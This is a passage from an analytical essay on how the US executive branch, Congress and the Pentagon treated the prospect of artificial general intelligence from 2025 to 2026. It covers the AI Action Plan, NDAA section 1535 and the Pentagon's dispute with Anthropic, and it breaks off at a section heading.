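The 2025 Action Plan also says that AI will need new infrastructure "like most general-purpose technologies of the past". The 2021 commission's executive summary had insisted that AI was not even comparable to a technology such as electricity. On this point the Action Plan claims less for AI, although AI had improved enormously since 2021.

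### The three pillars

The Action Plan's first pillar is faster innovation. The plan calls on agencies to remove rules that slow AI down and to limit AI funding for states whose own rules might make the money less effective. It describes the main bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in fields such as health care, rather than a lack of good models. It therefore proposes trial sites where companies could test AI tools under regulators' supervision.

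The Action Plan also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Start-ups and universities can adapt these models to their own needs, and the plan saw "geostrategic value" in American ones becoming the world's standard. It left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer", with no exception for very capable models. It did set a new condition for developers who wanted federal contracts for large language models, but the condition was unrelated to capability: their systems had to be free from "top-down ideological bias".

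The Action Plan's second pillar is infrastructure, which it sums up as "Build, Baby, Build!" It notes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan proposes to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, open federal land to them, stop power stations from closing early, and train more electricians and cooling technicians.

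The third pillar covers diplomacy and security, starting with exports. The Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and federal lenders would help to close the deals. To keep this technology from adversaries, the Action Plan proposed checking the location of advanced chips, controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as whole machines, and putting tariffs on allies that sold China what America would not. Trump later let American firms sell China some advanced chips, however.

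On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders to go with it, on AI exports, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in government. He signed none on testing frontier models or protecting the companies that make them, so those parts of the plan remained recommendations.

### The provisions nearest to AGI

Some of the plan's less prominent recommendations would matter a great deal if AGI were close. Several concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. The Action Plan recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI would run these tests "in partnership with" developers, so a company could still refuse, as it could under Biden.

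The Action Plan called for testing American models because their dangers were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Such testing is a sensible way to prepare for a cyberattack. But the reasoning assumes that rivals will soon have models as good as today's American ones. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the leader in AI will pull permanently ahead.

The Action Plan also called for officials to study rivals. CAISI was to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, and assess "the state of international AI competition". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to keep comparing how widely American and foreign national security services used AI. Intelligence agencies were also to prioritise collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects and to share it with the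 White House, the Energy Department and CAISI. That information might have shown whether China was racing to AGI, which the China commission had not asked anyone to check. But the plan lists this work last among measures to get Americans to adopt AI, which suggests that the drafters did not see it as central.

The Action Plan called for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing "in the event of a national emergency". If a war began while the largest data centres were busy with commercial chatbots, the Pentagon could then put its own work first, such as sorting satellite images or defending networks. This access would be even more valuable if a frontier model had become decisive by then. But the agreements do not by themselves show that the government expected AI to become a decisive weapon, since the Pentagon has similar arrangements with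 airlines for moving troops.

The Action Plan is much less demanding about the laboratories' secrets. It calls for the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees, but sets no minimum standard for protecting model weights. It does call for standards for high-security data centres able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", but these are for military and intelligence use. The plan justifies them partly by "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future", one of its few references to AI beyond that of 2025.

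The Action Plan came closest to the concerns of AGI researchers in a passage on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Control research looks for ways to keep a system from doing harm even when its operators cannot fully trust it, and robustness is a system's ability to withstand attempts to fool it. The plan acknowledged that the workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood" and that experts often could not explain a model's answer. It proposed a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, and a contest for academics to find flaws in AI systems.

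Researchers who fear losing control of a superintelligence want the same work done. The Action Plan calls for it because an unpredictable system is difficult to use in war, which would also be true of a system with fairly limited abilities.

The strictest safety measure in the Action Plan applies to biology. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need the genetic material, and would probably order it from a company that makes DNA. The Action Plan calls for every institution with federal research funding to be required to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and for this to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration was therefore willing to use compulsion where it thought a danger justified it, but the plan proposed none for frontier developers.

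### A second Manhattan Project, according to the energy secretary

Outside the plan, senior officials disagreed about how important AI was. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, repeatedly compared it to the atomic bomb. On 24 February 2025, outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he called AI the next Manhattan Project (Laskey, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*). The next day he told journalists in Albuquerque, "Now we have a second Manhattan Project coming" (Grover, 2025). In a post on X on 15 July, eight days before the plan came out, he applied the same label to "the AI race" (The Hill, *Trump Energy secretary*).

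On a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 28 February, Wright also said that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years", according to the laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. This forecast was more definite than anything in the Action Plan, but it was about AI in general rather than AGI. He had come for a one-day session in which more than 1,000 government scientists tried out companies' frontier models on research problems. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as adding that "first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

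Wright seems to have meant that AI needed the same urgency as the atomic bomb, many of the same laboratories and a lot of electricity. He did not propose that the state build or own AGI. The comparison came up again in November with the Genesis Mission.

### Vance on safety, jobs and China

Vice President JD Vance set the administration's tone at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be American and built with American chips, and said that AI "will never replace human beings". In his best-known line, he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). But he added that not all safety concerns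 should "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

That day, Vance compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). The steam engine changed the balance of power between states, but over many decades, and no country kept it to itself.

Vance had thought about more extreme possibilities. He had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if systems seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

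In this answer, Vance saw loss of control as a problem that competition with China might prevent the United States from solving. In Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he told the radio host Glenn Beck that he does not want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets against modern Chinese weapons. This is close to a claim that AI could be decisive in war, since an army with muskets would lose badly.

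Vance was much more relaxed about employment. When a journalist compared the Action Plan's optimism to earlier promises about free trade, he replied that he was sceptical AI would destroy everyone's job and that trade and immigration were bigger threats, as NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job* (2025) reports. Someone who expected AGI soon could hardly have been so calm about office work, so Vance apparently took the military race more seriously than the technology that would make it decisive.

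### Sacks's case against a rapid take-off

Sacks gave the fullest official argument that AGI was not imminent. He posted it on X on 9 August 2025 (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in full and agreed with it in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks argued against the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the first company whose models can improve themselves soon has a superintelligence and nobody can catch up. He said that if this were happening, one model should be pulling ahead, but the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. Models also still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He called AGI "overhyped" and said that "Oppenheimer has left the building". Less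 than six months earlier, Wright had said nearly the opposite at Oppenheimer's house.

Sacks described the market well enough, but his conclusion about AGI doesn't follow. A take-off of this kind begins only once models can do most AI research. Close competition in August 2025 was evidence that this had not yet happened, but weak evidence about 2027 or 2030. *AI 2027* did not predict that one company would already be far ahead by that summer. Sacks conceded part of this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

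His argument is also about companies, whereas the stakes for a government depend mainly on how countries compare. Five American firms could be level with each other and well ahead of every Chinese firm. If all five reached AGI at about the same time, none would have a monopoly, but the United States might still have an advantage that China could not offset.

Sacks also thought the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power" that used AI for censorship and control, and he valued competition between private companies partly because it made this harder. He would therefore have had a reason to oppose government control even if he had expected AGI soon. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still attacking pessimists about AI in January 2026, and it also reported that by June, when he had left his post, he was warning against nationalising AI companies.

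Unlike Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan, Sacks discussed AGI openly while in office, and he argued that it was not close. So although the plan does not mention AGI, he probably did not privately believe it was near. Kratsios, Rubio or the officials who drafted the research passages may have thought differently.

### Was "dominance" another word for AGI?

Several phrases in the plan support that reading. In the opening passage, Trump says that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and that America needs "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The drafters wanted the country to have the world's most powerful AI systems. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) interprets the plan as treating dominance in AI as the foundation of national security. An official who believed in AGI might also have had good reasons to avoid the term,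 which sounds like science fiction to voters and like a threat to Beijing.

The plan's proposals are better evidence of what officials expected from AI than its rhetoric is, because officials who expected a decisive technology would have proposed different policies from officials promoting an industry.

| Subject | If "dominance" meant AGI | If it meant a strong industry | What the plan contains |
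|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A description of the system, and a way to tell when it was near | A larger share of the world market | The "largest AI ecosystem" |
| Best models | Guaranteed state access and power to delay a release | Companies decide | Voluntary tests; companies decide |
| Model weights | Compulsory security, and limits on publishing them | Help against theft, and support for open models | Help against theft, and support for open models |
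| Exports | Sales only to the closest allies | Sales to as many friendly countries as possible | Sales to all countries that join an American "alliance" |
| Foreign projects | Intelligence on them, and a plan in case one succeeded | Studies of rival products | Intelligence and studies, but no such plan |
| Workers | Preparation for machines that do most office work | Training | Training, and studies of "a range of potential AI impact levels" |

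The industrial reading fits the plan much better than the AGI reading does. The clearest evidence is the plan's support for open-weight models, since a state cannot keep an advantage that anyone can download. A defender of the AGI reading could reply that open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so officials could promote older models while guarding the newest. Sacks himself put open models at 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for a fraction of the cost. But the plan has no rule that would stop a developer from publishing the most capable model in the world.

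Export policy also suggests that the administration saw winning as having the most customers. In May 2025 Sacks justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the need "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The sales make less sense if winning means building AGI first, because they send scarce computing power abroad, though the United States might still prefer that to seeing the Gulf states turn to China. Rubio also had customers in mind when he said in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan that winning was "non-negotiable" and that the world should continue "to run on American technology".

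Trump's remark about the balance of power is only limited evidence that he recognised the stakes of AGI, because he was referring to "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence" and not to AI alone. The China commission had used a similar phrase to cover batteries and biotechnology.

The plan also goes beyond ordinary industrial policy. It calls for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign AI projects, for the military to have priority access to computing in a national emergency, and for research into why AI systems behave as they do. The drafters clearly believed that AI had serious military uses and dangers that nobody fully understood. They could have believed this about a dual-use technology well short of AGI, and their concern about slow adoption suggests that they had such a technology in mind.

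The plan also had no budget and hardly any deadlines, whereas Biden's memorandum had given agencies dates. Sacks may have been right about AGI in August 2025, but he conceded that the situation could change, and the plan made no one responsible for noticing if it did. CAISI's assessments of American and foreign systems might have revealed a take-off in time, but only if the company concerned had given the testers access.

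## AGI as a contingency to plan for: Congress from 2024 to 2026

The Action Plan of July 2025 left nobody responsible for noticing whether AGI was getting closer. Congress gave part of that job to the Pentagon in the yearly law that sets defence policy, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 ordered the secretary of defence to form a committee of senior officers and officials to plan for AI systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Neither Biden's orders nor the Action Plan had used that term, and the two commissions that had used it could only give advice. By the time the act became law, senators had proposed much stronger measures.

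### Licences, superintelligence and nationalisation

In April 2024 the senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a framework for dealing with extreme risks from AI. They were worried that AI could help people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Biden's order only required developers to report on such models, whereas the senators suggested that developers should need a licence before releasing them.

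That December the four, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. Only two weeks of that Congress remained, and the bill lapsed without a vote in January 2025. Romney left the Senate the same month.

Romney's group had organised its proposals around particular weapons, but members of the House select committee on China discussed AGI itself at a hearing on 25 June 2025. This committee is separate from the China commission that had proposed a state AGI programme. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that extremely powerful AI might arrive within about 18 months. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to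 obey the laws that apply to people. Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked whether a country might lose control of an advanced system, leaving the rest of the world to deal with it as an independent actor.

Some members of the committee were asking about losing control of AGI as well as about losing a race to build it, even though the committee existed to study rivalry with China. Their questions did not commit them to act, and Clark's company stood to gain if lawmakers believed that its product would soon matter a great deal.

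In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have set up a programme at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that did not take part would have been barred from deploying their models and fined at least $1 million for each day they deployed one anyway. The department would also have had to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

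The bill set a fairly low bar for superintelligence. A system had to match or exceed people in most domains, work by itself for long periods, and be able to modify itself in ways that might escape human control. Such a system would be closer to a self-improving AGI than to a mind far beyond the best human experts, so the nationalisation clause could have become relevant sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

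Hawley and Blumenthal had put state ownership on an official list of possibilities, which Biden and Trump had both avoided doing. But they asked only for a study of it, and their aim was to contain a danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later.

### What section 1535 orders

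The committee that Congress did create began as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), which the Republican Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. Both chambers then put versions of the idea into their defence bills, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that had lobbied on the act. Negotiators published the compromise on 7 December, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) covered it the next day. By then the committee had lost the word "General" from its name and become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

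The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It gives the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to and including AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, among them frontier models, AI agents, brain-like computer hardware and new chip designs;
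- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- study how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, ways for people to override it, resource needs and measurable goals;
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences.

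The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other named members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's AI chief, and the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance. The secretary of defence can add others from the department.

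These people decide what the armed forces buy and how they fight. The list omits the under secretary for policy, whose staff would normally consider what a new technology means for deterrence or for relations with China. It also omits anyone from the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, or CAISI, the civilian centre that tests frontier models. The secretary could add the under secretary, but could not easily add the others. As Congress composed it, the committee is much better suited to considering how the armed forces should use AGI than what the United States should do if an American company built it.

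The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. The report may have a classified annex, but the rest has to be public. The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027.

### A plan for something the law does not define

Section 1535 does not define AGI. It does define "artificial intelligence", using the definition in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which sets no standard of ability. Rounds's bill did define AGI, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, so negotiators dropped the definition between July and December.

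Lawmakers may have had a good reason to leave AGI undefined, since a poor definition in a statute is hard to change. Lawfare, which also noted the missing definition, used a common understanding of AGI as AI that can automate most jobs requiring human thinking. But the committee has to forecast when AGI might arrive and find out whether adversaries are pursuing it, and both answers depend on what counts as AGI. This is especially true for China, because the Chinese term that Luong describes, "general AI", is looser.

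The law also mentions AGI by name in only some of the committee's tasks: the policy, the forecast and the two studies of adversaries. For the military study and the strategy, it refers only to "advanced or general purpose" AI, which the Pentagon already had. The committee could therefore comply with the law even if its strategy covered only chatbots.

### Did the Pentagon form the committee?

In *The NDAA*, legal think tank analysts Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. They note that this doesn't prove neglect, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. By early December the committee had published nothing, and its report was not yet due.

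The Pentagon had become less open in the meantime. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, whose head sits on the committee, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after Trump's change of vocabulary in September. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's website no longer named anyone except its chief and his principal deputy. Spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. Outsiders are therefore less likely to hear about the committee's work before the report comes out, though none of this concerns the committee directly.

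Basumallik and colleagues thought the committee might be useful, because a deadline for reporting to Congress can make a crowded bureaucracy attend to something it would otherwise put off. They also saw ways it could fail. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It might meet only three or four times before reporting, and its members, who already have demanding jobs, could hand the work to subordinates with less power to settle disagreements. The Pentagon's leadership was also in a hurry. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Officials who agree with him have little reason to spend long on guardrails for systems that don't exist yet.

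One senator, the Republican Jim Banks, tried to keep the committee going. On 3 March 2026 he wrote to Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His questions were better than the ones in the statute. He asked how far behind China was in model performance and computing power, whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre, and how China might sabotage American AI development.

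Banks also asked whether AI systems that become good enough at AI research to improve themselves rapidly could give one side "an enduring AI lead over the other". This is nearly the same as asking whether AGI would be a decisive strategic asset. In the law, Congress had asked the committee what adversaries might do with AGI and how the Pentagon might use it, but not whether the first side to build it would stay ahead.

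### What a planning mandate shows

Armed forces plan for many things they do not expect. In 1930 the US Army and Navy approved a plan for war with the British Empire. An order to plan for an event is therefore little evidence of how likely Congress thinks it is, only that Congress would regret being unprepared. Banks gave much the same reason in his letter: "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly."

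Section 1535 clearly passes the naming test. It only partly passes the nearness test, since Congress thought AGI close enough to start planning for but gave no date, and told the committee to look "across multiple time horizons". Rounds and his colleagues were asking for a forecast because they did not have one. The 2027 expiry date is weak evidence of urgency, because Congress often gives temporary committees a short life, and it would be odd to abolish the committee in 2027 if it expected AGI in 2030.

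The text fails on decisiveness because it describes no advantage that rivals could not offset. It treats AGI as a very capable system that might appear in American or enemy networks and that commanders would need the power to overrule. It also fails on control, because the policy it calls for would govern the Pentagon's own use of AI but would not bind the companies building it. It does little better on commitment, because it provides no money.

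The seniority of the committee's members is some evidence of deeper concern, since Congress does not often ask the second-ranking officer of every service to meet four times a year about a technology that nobody has built. But it is easy to name senior officers in a statute. It is also hard to know how many legislators had an opinion on AGI, because they did not vote on section 1535 separately. They voted on an enormous defence act that Congress treats as essential every year, with nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The section does show that a few interested legislators could put AGI into law without anyone removing it as ridiculous, although someone did remove the term from the committee's name.

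Other parts of the same act dealt with the AI that existed in 2025. Section 1533 ordered a Pentagon team to devise a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses by June 2027. The first assessments of major systems were due by January 2028, by which time developers would have released many new models. Section 6601 came closer to treating AI as an asset by requiring the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, according to Lawfare, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Like Biden's memorandum, which addressed the same threat, the act set no compulsory security standard.

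### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The most detailed plan for AGI that anyone in Congress had written by mid-2026 was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which the Republican Pat Harrigan offered to the House defence bill in June. Its basic idea was to make AGI part of the job of the Pentagon's AI chief. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in politics, had included the same basic idea in its March list of proposals, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026).

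Harrigan's amendment would have created a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative". It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. This definition reflects a security official's concerns, and a system that excelled at biology and hacking but was very poor at accountancy could meet it.

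The initiative would have run war games about AGI, looked for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers, and written plans for a crisis, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. Neither Biden's memorandum nor the Action Plan had included such crisis plans. Harrigan suggested borrowing from the Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrets to keep others from obtaining AGI. He also wanted at least half the technical staff to have a graduate degree or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and some to spend 90 days or more working at AI companies.

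Harrigan also revived the China commission's proposal but, unlike the commissioners, wanted it studied before anyone decided whether to go ahead. Under his version, the Pentagon would "assess the value" of its own centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI, including the project's size, location, chain of command, defences against spies and effects on other countries.

The full House votes on an amendment like this only if the Rules Committee allows it. In July, Basumallik and colleagues described the House and Senate versions of the defence bill. They listed provisions on AI agents, the reporting of AI failures, competition among suppliers and adversaries' AI capabilities, but no AGI initiative.

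Both chambers were more interested in autonomous weapons. The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required it to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate version set out a much more detailed policy. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interpreted the two bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Legislators who distrusted the Pentagon would have wanted to limit how it used the weapons it had, and AGI would have seemed remote by comparison.

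### The bills of September 2026

Outside the defence act, senators began to propose stronger measures. On 21 July 2026 the Democrat Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced a plan for compulsory testing of the most advanced models, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available.

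The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million over a year, which a leading developer could treat as a business expense. The transfer of weights matters more, because it would have given an intelligence agency a copy of every new American frontier model before any customer had it. Warner presented this as a way to find dangers, and it would have served that purpose, but it would also have given foreign spies one more place to steal the models from.

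By mid-September, Senate negotiators from both parties were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Republican John Kennedy had also proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which reporters called a "kill switch" bill. On 23 September, the independent Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

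Sanders took superintelligence more seriously than the Action Plan did, and reached the opposite conclusion to the China commission's. He wanted no one to have it, including the American government. His bill and Kennedy's claimed extensive control over AI but treated it only as a hazard, so they are poor evidence that Congress was coming to see AGI as a strategic prize.

None of the bills had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the request failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

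On the day Trump signed his order on "Super Intelligence", Warner tried the shortcut with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection shows only that one senator was opposed, and the bill can still go through committee and debate. Warner can hardly have expected a law that would affect the industry so much to pass without debate five weeks before the 3 November election. He said he would keep pushing it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election.

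## Control over private frontier models: the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the June 2026 directives

While senators drafted bills in the summer of 2026 to test or block frontier models, the Trump administration was already doing some of both without a new law. In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's Claude models, and it threatened to compel the San Francisco company to supply them on the Pentagon's terms. In June officials wanted more limits on who else could have such models, and a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest. The government may have taken these steps because it thought the models were decisive, but a stubborn supplier in February and a hacking scare in June would also explain them.

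### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Pentagon staff worked under looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding to attack.

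Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", in the same memo that put speed ahead of perfect alignment.

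Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. Any manufacturer might say this about a product, and the objection would presumably no longer apply once the product improved. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still wrong. That objection gets stronger as models improve, and it is the more political of the two because it puts a company's judgement in place of Congress's.

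### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

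Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, which it had refused to do. Biden had used the same law only to demand information. Hegseth's threat was a bolder claim of state power than any in the documents of 2021 to 2025. Whether the act allows such an order is unclear, and he never tested it.

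Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label, which is meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but wanted the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon found replacements.

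As the California judge later observed, a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two threats make more sense as bargaining, because both were aimed at the same concession. If Hegseth had thought that Claude was irreplaceable, he would have tried to seize the use of it. He instead chose the penalty that would leave the Pentagon without it, so he evidently believed that other companies' models would be adequate.

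His insistence that no vendor have a veto is also weak evidence of how he viewed AGI, because a defence secretary would say the same to a missile manufacturer that wanted to approve targets. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help move its work to another supplier.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two separate statutes. It won the first case on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote after two of the three actions it defended. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that had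 criticised them in the press.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, and called the broad measures "illegal and baseless". It noted that the Pentagon had continued negotiating immediately after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

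The other case went against Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the label. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. On 25 September they upheld the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a risk.

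On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon could go on using the 2018 act to exclude Claude from contracts, although the far wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had failed in court in California. Neither court had to decide whether the government may force a developer to drop its limits.

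### Mythos

In April 2026, with the lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company at first offered it only to selected users. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, traces the executive order of 2 June directly to this announcement.

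The White House started far from controlling frontier models, since its Action Plan had left developers to decide what to release. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not stay "on the sidelines".

The change in officials' thinking seems to have been fairly narrow. They now accepted that a commercial model could be a serious hacking tool on the day of its release, and that the government needed to see it before criminals and foreign spies did. Biden's officials had made a similar argument in 2023, when it was still mostly a prediction. Because Mythos was a general-purpose model, its skill at hacking could also have led officials to ask what else such models would soon do as well as experts, but the documents they wrote in June don't address that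 question.

By August, officials were discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, even though the Pentagon was still defending the supply chain label in court. The judge took these discussions as a sign that officials had never really feared sabotage.

### Executive Order 14409

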